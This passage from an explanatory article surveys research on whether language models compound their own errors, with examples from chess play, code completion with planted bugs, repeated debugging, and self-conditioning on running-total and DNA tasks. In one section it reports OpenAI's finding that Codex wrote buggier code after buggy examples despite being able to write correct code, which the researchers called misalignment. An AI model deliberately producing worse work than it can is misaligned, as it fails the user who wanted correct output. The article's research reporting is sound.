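Carlini also gave an example where imitation seems the better explanation. The Bongcloud is a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. When he played it, the model replied by moving its own king out, one of the worst moves available, even though the prompt named the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. People often answer the Bongcloud this way for fun, so the model was probably predicting a joke game correctly.

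### Bad moves and illegal moves

Illegal moves help to separate the two explanations. Lichess doesn't let anyone play an illegal move, so even the weakest player in Chess-GPT's training data never made one. A model that imitates weak players should therefore play bad but legal moves. Illegal moves suggest that it has lost track of the position or never learned the rules properly. (The case is less clear for general models such as GPT-4, which have also read web pages where people get chess wrong.)

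*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, from 2023, reports illegal moves that are hard to explain as imitation of human mistakes. When each prompt included the full list of moves played so far, ChatGPT usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves before it started making illegal ones. In one game, it was ahead by two queens and a rook when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33, a mistake that even human beginners rarely make. Generating the move again didn't help. In another game, it played legally after a deliberately bizarre opening and delivered checkmate on move 19, so a strange opening alone didn't cause illegal moves.

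A commenter suggested that ChatGPT loses track of the position because some pieces move several times and others are captured, which makes the list of moves harder to interpret. If so, the model would make more errors later in a game even if it had made no earlier mistakes.

In another game, GPT-3.5 itself had to write out the position in FEN, a compact code for the pieces on each row. It got the code wrong from the start, made its first illegal move on move 7, and made many more from about move 13. As in Razied's example, the model's input included its own false descriptions of the board, and its play broke down sooner than usual. But this was only one game, and the commenter who ran it blamed the notation, which is much rarer in training data than lists of moves.

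*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) provides stronger evidence that unusual histories can lead to illegal moves. It uses adversarial sequences, in which the opponent's moves are chosen to trick a model into playing illegally. Models trained on large collections of human games, including one of 16 million Lichess games, were surprisingly hard to trick from ordinary openings, but not when the games began with 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves per player. The proposed explanation is that these models strongly favour familiar, strategically good lines of play, where legal moves are easy to predict, and haven't fully learned how moves change the board. Chess-GPT's training data was similar, so imitation of weak players probably isn't the full explanation for it either.

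### Legal play in unfamiliar positions

Unfamiliar positions alone don't make every chess model collapse. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) describe a model that mostly doesn't fail on them. They trained the model, which has 270 million parameters, on about 525 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's choice of best move. They removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

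The model then played legal moves in 97.2% of positions with extra pieces, 97.6% of those with same-coloured bishops, and 96.5% of starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal. Move quality fell much more. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary test positions, about 30% of those with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, and 2% of the boards full of knights.

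In complete games, its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960, and 95.96% in Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king. If these rates are constant, a player making 40 moves would avoid illegal moves in about 97% of standard games, 77% of Chess960 games and 19% of Horde games. Small differences in the rate per move become large over a whole game, as in LeCun's formula.

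However, this model reads only the current position, not the moves that led to it. It receives the correct board every time, so an earlier misreading can't affect its next move. The result shows that a model can follow the rules in positions far from its training data, but not that it could keep track of such positions over a long game.

General-purpose models do much worse in unfamiliar positions when they have little time to reason. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), every tested GPT model, including GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, chose illegal moves at least 70% of the time in out-of-distribution positions. Earlier mistakes in the models' own play can't have caused this, because the test supplied the positions.

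Some models can also detect an impossible position. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate illegal positions, such as one with a king missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of them, the most of any model. The others were more likely to give a score as if the position were legal. So a model doesn't always accept a false premise about the board, at least when someone else supplies it.

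### Full games by current models

Tests of full games give very different results, partly because they differ in what the model sees and what counts as a failure. *ChessArena* (2026) had 13 language models play more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that played at random. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026), only about half the moves by GPT-4.1-mini and Kimi-K2 were legal. At that rate, a model would have practically no chance of completing a normal game. Prompts that asked for calculation or teaching produced much longer explanations, but didn't consistently make the moves more accurate or more often legal.

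The best recent models almost always play legally. A developer's public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, lists legal-move rates of 99.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, and 99.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, released that November. Gemini 4 Argon reached 100%, but over only six games. A model with a 99.7% rate has about an 89% chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one. These models had estimated Lichess ratings above 2100, but the estimates are rough because each model had played fewer than 20 games.

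The leaderboard gives the model the current position as well as the list of moves, which makes the game easier to track. After an illegal move, the model gets one more chance before it forfeits. The high rates therefore show that current models can choose legal moves when they are given the position, but are weaker evidence of whether they could reconstruct the board after misreading it. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also reports a large improvement in chess from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. According to Chessdom, the first chess contest on Game Arena used text input with no tools and no checks on whether moves were legal.

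Many failures in these tests come from responses the program can't interpret, not from misreading the board. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 54 of 76 models had some games that ended abnormally. Of the faulty responses, 62.1% contained no recognisable action and 37.9% were illegal moves. A model that writes a paragraph instead of a command will lose the game, even if it has tracked every piece correctly.

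Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested how much outside checking helps. RedPajama, a general model, gave a valid move in 19.3% of puzzle positions with one try, 50.8% with ten tries, and 95.3% with ten tries plus feedback from a chess engine on what was wrong. The model sometimes kept repeating invalid moves despite the feedback, so after three failures in a row Tang's program deleted the feedback and started again from the original prompt. This suggests a record of failed attempts can stop being useful, though Tang didn't measure how much the restarts contributed.

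### Training on strong players' games

A model's behavior after a mistake may also depend on whose games it learned from. According to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted in Simon Willison's *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, GPT-4's training data included chess games as lists of moves, but "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher".

This filter should make GPT-4's typical moves stronger. It doesn't limit how well the model can play, since a model sampled at low temperature can play better than the games it learned from. But the filter probably also leaves fewer examples of what to do after a terrible move. Players rated 1800 blunder less often than beginners, and when they lose a rook for nothing they often resign, which ends the game record. GPT-4 had just lost a rook for nothing when it suggested its three illegal captures against Stockfish.

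The filter also makes imitation of weak players a less convincing explanation for GPT-4 than for Chess-GPT, whose training games had an average rating of 1690. GPT-4 may still have learned about weak play from other text, such as lessons and forum discussions. OpenAI didn't say in its statement how the filter affected GPT-4's play, and nobody outside the company can train a second GPT-4 without the filter to compare.

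Tang compared three versions of a small model called KinGPT, each trained on different data. The version trained on positions from games between copies of Stockfish gave legal moves in only 28.3% of puzzle positions. The version trained on puzzles did so in 98.5%, and the version trained on both did so in 99.5%. Tang concluded that the kind of positions in the training data largely determines whether a model plays legally. But the first version was trained on about 55,000 positions and the other two on more than 13 million, so the amount of data may explain much of the difference.

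Razied thought the fix was a huge collection of models' mistakes with the correct continuations, and doubted that anyone could ever produce one. Something similar already exists for chess. Mészáros and colleagues used positions from ordinary Lichess games, good and bad, with Stockfish's best move for each one. Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds per position, so labelling all of them would take one computer about 25 years, or a thousand computers about nine days. Most kinds of writing have no equivalent of Stockfish to supply the right continuation.

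## What does a model do with code that already contains a bug?

Computer code is another good place to look for models building on their mistakes, because anyone can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Later lines of a program can often make up for an earlier wrong one, unlike in chess, where a player can't take back a lost rook. A model that has to keep a buggy beginning may therefore still be able to finish with a working program.

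How a model handles buggy code depends on whether the experimenter or the model itself wrote the bug, and on whether the model has to continue the code as it stands or may change it.

### Buggy examples in the prompt

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI tested Codex, a family of models it had trained further on code from GitHub. The prompts contained example programs, followed by a new task. Some examples were high quality, while others had subtle bugs, such as a single-character typo or a loop that stops one step early. Such code often runs without an error message but gives a wrong answer.

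Codex wrote buggy programs more often after buggy examples than after good ones, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with model size. (The appendix shows this in a graph and doesn't state the rates in the text.) The bugs were only in the examples, so they didn't prevent Codex from writing a correct program.

OpenAI's researchers called this misalignment. They define a model as misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. Codex's results with the good examples showed that it could write better code. For the second condition, the researchers assumed without testing that a little extra training would let Codex detect the instruction to write correct code.

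They also considered whether the model performs worse on buggy code because it is so unlike the training data. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. The same two explanations are possible for Chess-GPT's play after random moves, but for buggy code, imitation of a careless author seems the better one.

The gap could grow even if every model were equally easy to mislead. If buggy examples halved every model's success rate, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would lose 10 percentage points, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would lose 30. Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when it had no examples, so part of the gap probably comes from good examples helping rather than buggy ones hurting.

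### One flipped operator

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave a model unfinished programs that already contained a bug. They made the bugs in correct solutions from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. They replaced one operator in a solution with its opposite, such as + with −, or == ("equals") with != ("does not equal"), and kept the change only if it made the solution fail a test. They then cut the program off at or after the changed line, which left 1,896 partial programs from 107 problems, and gave the model each partial program with its problem description.

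One of the problems asks for a function that compares two strings of 0s and 1s. It should write 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ, so "010" and "110" should give "100". The model received this beginning, here in slightly simplified form and with different variable names:

```python
def string_xor(first, second):
    def compare(x, y):
        if x != y:
            return '0'
```

The first line names the function and its two inputs. The second starts a small helper function that compares one digit from each string. The third line originally said `x == y`. After the change, the helper returns 0 when the digits differ, which is the wrong way round. CodeGen, an open model with 2 billion parameters, typically continued like this:

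```python
        else:
            return '1'
    return ''.join([compare(x, y) for x, y in zip(first, second)])
```

The first two lines return 1 when the digits match, which is also wrong. The last line pairs up the digits, applies the helper to each pair and joins the results. For "010" and "110", the pairs are 0 and 1, 1 and 1, and 0 and 0, so the program returns "011" instead of "100". Every line the model wrote would have been correct if line 3 had still used `==`.

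The model could still have made this program work, for example by ignoring the helper in its last line and comparing the digits directly. It worked around the bug in another problem, where the program had to compare different numbers in a list but the flipped operator picked out each number paired with itself. The model wrote `continue`, which skips those pairs, and then compared the rest correctly.

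Such rescues were rare. The table shows how often a single completion by CodeGen passed all the tests. The contest bugs come from a second set of 292 beginnings, which Dinh and colleagues took from programs that people submitted to programming contests and later corrected.

| What the model received | Flipped operator, 2B model | Flipped operator, 16B model | Contest bug, 2B model | Contest bug, 16B model |
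|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning | 54.9% | 68.9% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Buggy beginning | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| No beginning | 9.3% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 17.6% |
| Buggy beginning, repaired before completion | 24.9% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 9.7% |
| Buggy beginning, repaired after completion | 23.6% | 24.1% | 4.7% | 7.7% |

The models did worse when given a buggy beginning to a program than when given none, though for the contest problems they always received the lines that read the input. The larger model was about twice as good as the smaller one at writing a program from scratch, but only slightly better at finishing one whose beginning contained a flipped operator.

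These rates are low partly because of how Dinh and colleagues chose the bugs. They kept only changes that made the original ending fail, so a model that writes the usual ending will fail too. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model writes a different ending when the code contains a bug.

### Did the models miss the bug?

The models mostly completed buggy code as if the bug weren't there. When Dinh and colleagues inspected the 2B model's failures, the most common completion was the same with and without the bug in 90% of cases. They also attached the endings written for buggy beginnings to the correct beginnings. When the bug was a flipped operator, 40.8% of the resulting programs passed, not far below the 54.9% for endings written after a correct beginning.

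Here the model continues as though the mistake weren't there, though the resulting program is still broken. In Razied's chess example, the model instead treats the mistake as true, writing that the queen is gone and then playing as if it were.

The contest bugs gave a very different result, which Dinh and colleagues don't discuss. Only 4.6% of programs passed after the same swap, compared with 37.8% for endings written after a correct beginning. The models must have written different endings after these bugs. They may have adapted to the bugs, or real beginners' code may have led them to write worse code in general, as with Codex. The mismatch could also come from how the programs were split. Each beginning was the first half of a submission, so if the correction added or removed a line, the two beginnings could stop at different places, and an ending written for one might not fit the other.

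A language model's token probabilities can reveal a flipped operator. To find the line to repair, Dinh and colleagues compared the probability of each token in the beginning of the program with that of the model's most likely token at the same position. In their illustration, the model gives `==` a probability of 0.01 where it gives `!=` 0.95. The line with the largest difference was the one with the bug in about 82% of the operator examples and 53% of the contest examples. So information about the bug was available when a model read the operator, but it usually had no effect on what CodeGen wrote afterwards.

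A surprising token isn't always a mistake, though, and repairs can damage correct code. On the operator problems, when the beginning of the program was correct, repairing the finished program cut the 2B model's success rate from 54.9% to 27.7%. Rewriting the most suspicious line before completion lowered it only to 49.6%. Anyone using these repairs without knowing whether the code has a bug has to weigh these losses against the gains.

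The models in these experiments are old, and they couldn't change the code they were given. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) let models edit existing code to adapt it to a new setting, where some of it no longer worked correctly. The study examined 1,250 failed attempts by four models. In nearly 60% of them, the model copied the bug unchanged. In up to 9.65%, it fixed the bug but introduced a new one elsewhere. Because these percentages cover only failed attempts, they don't measure how often models miss such bugs, but they do show that bugs can survive even when a model is free to edit the code.

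A copied bug looks the same whether the model missed it or kept it out of deference to the code it was given. To tell which happened, one could show the same model the same code and ask whether it contains a bug. A model that points out the bug when asked but copies it when editing would be deferring to the code. The Codex result suggests something like deference, because the model could write better code and didn't. Dinh and colleagues' operator results look more like the model failed to notice the bug, or at least failed to use what it had registered.

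### Bugs that the model writes itself

Planted bugs may be a poor guide to how a model handles bugs it wrote itself. A flipped operator is usually a token the model would rarely write, so the model's probabilities can reveal the bug. The model is more likely to have assigned a high probability to a bug of its own.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, studied how such bugs arise. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, and cut each program off just before the buggy line. The model then had to write the next line from a prefix that didn't contain the bug. In one example, the variable `iterator2` should get its value from `p2`, but the original programmer had used `p1`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

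Across seven models, the next line was closer to the historical bug about as often as it was to the correction, with averages of 149 and 151 lines per model. The remaining lines resembled neither. GPT-4o reproduced the exact bug 152 times and the exact correction 151 times. Guo and colleagues compared the text of the lines without running the programs, so some lines they counted as buggy may have worked.

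Of the lines counted as buggy, the share that matched the historical bug exactly ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues report an average of 44%, but their counts for the seven models add up to 415 exact copies among 1,043 buggy lines, or about 40%.

Memorization probably explains much of GPT-4o's figure. Defects4J is old and public, so its bugs and their fixes may well have been in the training data. On a newer collection of bugs from late 2021 to 2023, only about 21% of GPT-4o's buggy lines were exact copies. Gemma's share was 19%, slightly higher than on Defects4J. So models sometimes make the same mistake as the human programmer even when they are less likely to have seen the bug.

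GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly in 12% of the places where a programmer had once made a mistake, compared with 30% for ordinary lines from the same projects. An earlier mistake in the prefix can't explain this difference, because Guo and colleagues had removed the bug. These places are probably harder for both people and models.

Choosing the most typical of several completions didn't help much either. The chosen line was correct in about 51% of cases where it resembled either version, about the same as with a single completion. This kind of voting helps little when many of the wrong answers are the same.

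*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found an even stronger preference for bugs. It grouped pairs of buggy lines and their corrections by whether the training data contained the bug, the correction, both or neither. In every group, models wrote the bug much more often than the correction, even though the training data contained fewer bugs than corrections overall. The preference was strongest when the data contained only the bug.

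Yet the least likely token in the correction usually had a higher probability than the least likely token in the bug. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the buggy version has two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35, and the correct version has two tokens with probabilities of 0.4 each. The correct version has the higher minimum, but the model writes the buggy one more often, 21% of the time compared with 16%. So a model's probabilities may contain some sign of a bug it is about to write. But a program that checks only for very unlikely tokens would flag neither version.

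Models can have great difficulty repairing their own bugs, even when they are free to change any part of the program. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right but fill in and revise tokens anywhere in a text. The base model repaired none of 940 failing programs that it had written itself. The paper treats this separately from repairing a single error planted in a correct program, where the rest of the code is intact. A program that the model got wrong by itself may follow the wrong approach throughout. Left-to-right models may not be as bad at this, especially when they can see which tests failed.

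### Repeated debugging

In practice, programmers usually run a model's code, report what went wrong and ask for a correction. The model then works from its own faulty program, but with evidence that it is faulty. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models one attempt at each HumanEval problem and up to five attempts to fix it. They described the usefulness of attempt t with the curve

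E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the usefulness at the start and λ the rate at which it declines. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, λ was 0.97, so each attempt was only about 38% as useful as the one before. According to Adnan and Kuhn, most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

But the curve would decline even if failed attempts did no harm, because of the same mixing effect as with easy and hard prompts in LeCun's formula. Suppose a model fails on 100 problems. For 50 of them, each further attempt has a 50% chance of success, and for the other 50 it has no chance. The first round of debugging then solves 25% of the remaining problems, the second about 17% and the third about 10%.

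In their other, more informative experiment, Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts but deleted the conversation at a chosen point, so that the model started again from the problem description alone. When restarted after a single debugging attempt, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 151 of the 164 problems instead of 138, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 135 instead of 119. Restarting later, when the curve predicted an 80% loss of usefulness, improved the results of all nine models. With the earlier restart, seven improved and two each solved one problem fewer.

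Restarting helped even though it discards the error messages along with the faulty code, which suggests that the old conversation was holding the models back. A model that can see the faulty program may be more likely to repeat the same approach than one starting afresh. Deleting the program but keeping the error messages could show whether the code or the rest of the conversation was responsible. However, several of the gains were small enough to be chance, such as the one extra problem solved by the model Devstral.

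HumanEval is too easy to show whether the best models have this weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt and the rest within about two attempts, which left no decline to measure. Reasoning also did not clearly help Phi-4 debug its code. Phi-4-reasoning fixed 54% of its failures, and the ordinary Phi-4 fixed 59%. Adnan and Kuhn report that the reasoning model gained more from debugging, 22 percentage points compared with 10, but it had many more failures to fix, some of them probably because the test program couldn't interpret its answers.

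Real conversations can go wrong in the same way. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a user who asked GPT-4 to fix a program that produced five to seven items instead of ten. Each correction led to a different wrong number, until the user asked for a summary to take to a new chat.

Feedback doesn't help if the model follows bad advice instead. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested this by giving code models deliberately wrong instructions for fixing a bug. In each round, the model saw the problem, the current code, a failing test and a new wrong instruction tailored to that code. The test was evidence that something was wrong, so a model that made the code worse was following the instruction over that evidence. The models then tried to repair the damage using their own instructions, and the researchers compared this with the same kind of repair starting from the original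 bug.

The study calls the resulting collapse irrecoverable. However, these repeated rounds included only problems where the model had already followed a wrong instruction and broken more tests, so they can't show how often models follow wrong instructions. The damaged programs also had more wrong with them than the originals. A model might fail to repair them because its own errors mislead it, or simply because there is more to repair.

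## Do earlier mistakes cause later ones, or are long outputs just harder?

By its hundredth answer in a long output, a model has more text to read than it had at its tenth, and usually more of its own mistakes in that text. If its error rate has gone up, either could be the reason. A longer text is harder to search and has more details to keep track of, even if it is all correct. The earlier mistakes might also mislead the model, an effect called self-conditioning.

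Outputs with many early mistakes can also have many late ones even if the early mistakes don't cause the late ones. Suppose we pool the answers of two models, one that is right 95% of the time and one that is right half the time, and that earlier answers have no effect on later ones in either model. After ten correct answers in a row, the next one is right about 95% of the time, because nearly all such runs come from the better model. After five mistakes in ten answers, the next one is right about 50% of the time. The earlier answers predict how likely the next one is to be right, but correcting them wouldn't change that likelihood. A mix of easy and hard prompts can produce the same pattern with a single model.

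History injection avoids both problems. The experimenter replaces the model's earlier answers with a set that has a chosen error rate, then has the model give the next answer. If the model does worse on the hundredth answer than on the first when all the answers in between are correct, its own mistakes can't be the reason. If it does worse on the hundredth answer as the experimenter raises the error rate and keeps the history the same length, the mistakes are responsible.

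### Ten wrong answers to easy questions

A blogger tried a simple version of this on GPT-3.5 in 2023 to see whether wrong answers could start an "incorrectness cascade", in which a model's mistakes lock it into making more. Each question offered two options, such as "Apples are (red/blue)". The prompt contained up to ten earlier questions, all with wrong answers, followed by a new question for the model. The blogger tested ten different instructions, running each one 100 times with each number of wrong answers. One instruction told the model that it always answers correctly, and another that it had an IQ of 1,000.

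The blogger's first test seemed to show almost no effect, but it had a bug. Even after ten wrong answers in a row, GPT-3.5 gave another less than 15% of the time, unless the instruction asked for wrong answers. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its sender. The program had labelled the wrong answers as system messages, which normally contain the developer's instructions, instead of as the model's own replies.

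Correcting the labels changed the result. Under seven of the ten instructions, GPT-3.5 still made almost no mistakes after one or two wrong answers. Its error rate then rose by about 7 percentage points with each further wrong answer and reached roughly 70% after ten. Two other instructions, which in effect told the model to match the accuracy of its earlier answers, raised the error rate above 90% by the fourth wrong answer. Telling the model that it was extremely intelligent made no significant difference.

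The experiment had no condition with ten correct answers, so the extra length could in principle have caused the errors. But a model that had lost track would be guessing between two options and would be wrong about half the time, whereas GPT-3.5 was wrong 70% of the time. The bug also created an accidental control, because it gave the model the same kind of wrong answers at the same length but under a different sender's name. Those answers had little effect on its accuracy. GPT-3.5 apparently followed the pattern only when the wrong answers seemed to be its own.

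The experiment doesn't show that GPT-3.5 would have started a cascade by itself, because the blogger never fed the model's real answers back to it and the histories contained only mistakes. One or two wrong answers had hardly any effect, so an occasional mistake among correct answers probably wouldn't have had much either.

### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a much more thorough test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They designed a task in which each step is easy and the model needs no plan or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user sends one or more words, and the model adds their values to a running total that starts at zero. In one example, the user first sends "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The user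 then sends "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39. In the main experiment, the user sent one word per turn and the model had to reply with only the total.

One wrong total makes all the later totals wrong, even if the model adds perfectly from then on. To avoid counting these as new mistakes, Sinha and colleagues define accuracy by the change from one answer to the next. If the correct totals are 57 and −39 but the model writes 58 and −38, only the first answer counts as a mistake, because the model correctly subtracted 96 to get the second. A fall in accuracy on this measure therefore means that the model is making new mistakes.

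Under this measure, a model that corrected its mistake by going straight from 58 to the true total of −39 would lose a mark, because the change would be off by one. This probably matters little for models that answer without written reasoning. Even very large ones couldn't reliably add more than about six values in one turn, so they could hardly have recalculated a total from dozens of earlier words.

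The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and left the models' own answers in the conversation. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 1% error rate, it would take 69 turns for the chance to fall that low. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the constant error rate in LeCun's formula doesn't hold for this task.

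Models stayed close to perfect over long conversations when each answer stood alone, whether they had to look up one value per turn or add two numbers, so the individual operations weren't the problem. Accuracy slowly declined when the model had to keep a running total, even though the user supplied each value to add.

Random sampling doesn't explain the decline either. The trends were much the same at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable token, and majority voting at each turn helped only slightly. Some answers were counted as wrong because they broke the required format, such as "39 + 51 = 90" instead of "90", but for most models these were too rare to be the main cause.

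Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length caused some of the decline. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further even though the history stayed the same length, so earlier mistakes also contributed.

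When the history was correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But these three became less accurate as the number of mistakes in the history rose. A correct history of the same length hardly affected them, so almost all of that loss must come from the mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning increases with model size. However, a model whose accuracy starts close to 100% has more accuracy to lose, which also makes Codex's growing gap between good and buggy examples hard to interpret. It is safer to conclude only that increasing size doesn't eliminate self-conditioning. They suggest that the effect is connected to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Larger models are generally better at this, and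 a history of wrong totals is also a set of examples.

The planted mistakes may differ from those the models make on their own, and adding up dictionary values is unlike most real work. Sinha and colleagues did find what looked like self-conditioning in some failed agent runs. Showing a model only its most recent turns also reduced the effect in the running-total task. But they describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

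### Why did thinking help?

Thinking models did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards thinking models for completing a task, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way, mistakes included. The other is that the program deletes the model's written reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each new turn more independently. The researchers read some of this reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers.

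Training can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen3 models self-conditioned with thinking switched off, which they shouldn't have done if training had removed the tendency altogether. Training might still affect how the models reason with thinking on.

There may also be a simpler reason. If the models really ignored their earlier totals, they must have added up the values again from the beginning, and the wrong totals would then play no part in the calculation. This works only while the original words are still in the conversation. It wouldn't help a model whose own earlier output was the only record of what it had done. (It's unclear how a recalculated total would fare under the published accuracy measure, which checks the change from the previous answer. Either the researchers compared these answers with the true total, or the models did use the previous total without mentioning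 it.)

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, didn't have the same benefit. This was hard to test fairly, because changing only the final answer in an earlier turn would make it contradict the reasoning above it, and the model might react to the contradiction. So Sinha and colleagues also used a program to write the reasoning for the earlier turns, and the Gemma3 models still got worse as the share of mistakes in those turns rose.

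They also tried deleting the ordinary models' reasoning from earlier turns, as happens automatically with thinking models. The ordinary models then stopped reasoning altogether, even though the prompt told them to think step by step. These models seem to have copied the format of the bare answers left in the context. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether an ordinary model would also resist self-conditioning if it reasoned afresh at every turn.

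Telling the models to check the previous total before each new addition helped Gemma3 models at first. But the extra text filled their context window (the maximum amount of text a model can read) much sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Thinking also allowed models to add many more values in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected mistake in every 10,000 steps. A model that writes out its working still reads its own intermediate results, so a mistake there could mislead it in the same way as a wrong answer in an earlier turn. GPT-5 must have made very few such mistakes or corrected most of them.

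### Editing a model's own answer

The experimenters supplied the mistakes in those histories. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) instead changed parts of answers that models had written themselves.

They first built SALT, a set of tasks with long answers that have only one correct form, so that a program can check every part. The main results cover six tasks:

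- multiplying two matrices;
- multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of another;
- predicting the output of a Python program;
- working out which logical variables are true or false;
- listing all the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order;
- translating a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G.

The DNA rule is very simple, yet on average only 37.8% of the letters that models wrote were correct.

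Across more than 50 models, accuracy was higher early in an answer than later. Earlier mistakes were also correlated with later ones. When 15% of an answer so far was wrong, the next part was correct only about half the time. But the data pools models and problems, so differences in model ability and problem difficulty could produce much of the pattern, as in the example with two models.

The scoring may also make the link between earlier and later mistakes look stronger. Amit and colleagues compare each part of an answer with the correct part in the same position. If a model skips one DNA letter and translates all the others perfectly, every later letter is one place out and about three quarters of them count as wrong, so one mistake looks like many. They also tried a scoring method that allows for such shifts, which made a difference on some tasks.

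The correlation appeared in most of the tasks, though it was weaker for Python programs. It was about the same with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and reasoning models also did worse after earlier mistakes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for Qwen3's thinking mode, because the reasoning models here generated their reasoning before writing one long answer, whereas Qwen3 could generate new reasoning before every turn.

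To test for cause and effect, Amit and colleagues edited models' answers to the DNA task, where a mistake in one letter doesn't change what the next one should be. They cut an answer off at a certain letter, then corrected some of the mistakes before it or replaced some correct letters with random wrong ones. The model then wrote the next letter again, and they compared its accuracy after edited and unedited text for the same model, sequence and position. The analysis covers 51,260 cases, including 4,910 with unedited text.

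The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the chance that the next letter is correct. The adjusted rows separate the effect of the last ten letters from that of the whole answer so far.

| Where correctness changed | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer so far | +11.7 | −23.1 | 2.0 |
| Whole answer so far, adjusted | +8.3 | −21.4 | 2.6 |
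| Last ten letters | +6.3 | −23.8 | 3.8 |
| Last ten letters, adjusted | +2.5 | −16.4 | 6.6 |

Correcting earlier letters made the next one more likely to be right, and corrupting them made it less likely. Differences in ability or difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison uses the same model, sequence and position. On average, corrupting letters hurt two to nearly seven times as much as correcting them helped, but the averages cover edits of many sizes, so they don't compare the effects per letter changed.

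The smaller effect, from corrections, is probably the better guide to how much harm a model's own mistakes do. A correction removes a mistake the model made, while a corruption adds a random letter it might never have written there. Amit and colleagues caution that natural mistakes differ from their random ones in type and location.

The edits may also affect the model differently here than the wrong totals did in the addition task. To translate the next letter, a model has to find its place in the original sequence, and it may do this by matching the letters it has just written. Random changes could make it lose its place, and corrections could help it recover. This is probably not the full explanation, since the correctness of the whole answer had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten letters when the analysis separated the two.

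Amit and colleagues didn't vary length experimentally, but estimated its effect by comparing letters at different positions. The chance of a correct letter fell by 50 percentage points over the length of the answer, and still fell by 43 points after they adjusted for earlier mistakes. About 95% of the fall came within the first 67 letters.

They conclude that earlier mistakes determine the course of an answer and that length adds only limited difficulty. But their own estimates suggest that long DNA answers are much harder even when they contain no mistakes. With every earlier letter correct, the estimated chance of getting the next one right drops from 92% at the start to about 23% at the greatest length, which is no better than guessing among four letters. The chance drops from 25% to about 2% when every earlier letter is wrong.

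The largest models in the running-total experiment did not collapse like this over 100 turns when the history was correct. This may be because the user supplied the next word at each turn, so the model never had to find its place in a long sequence.

### How errors grow with length

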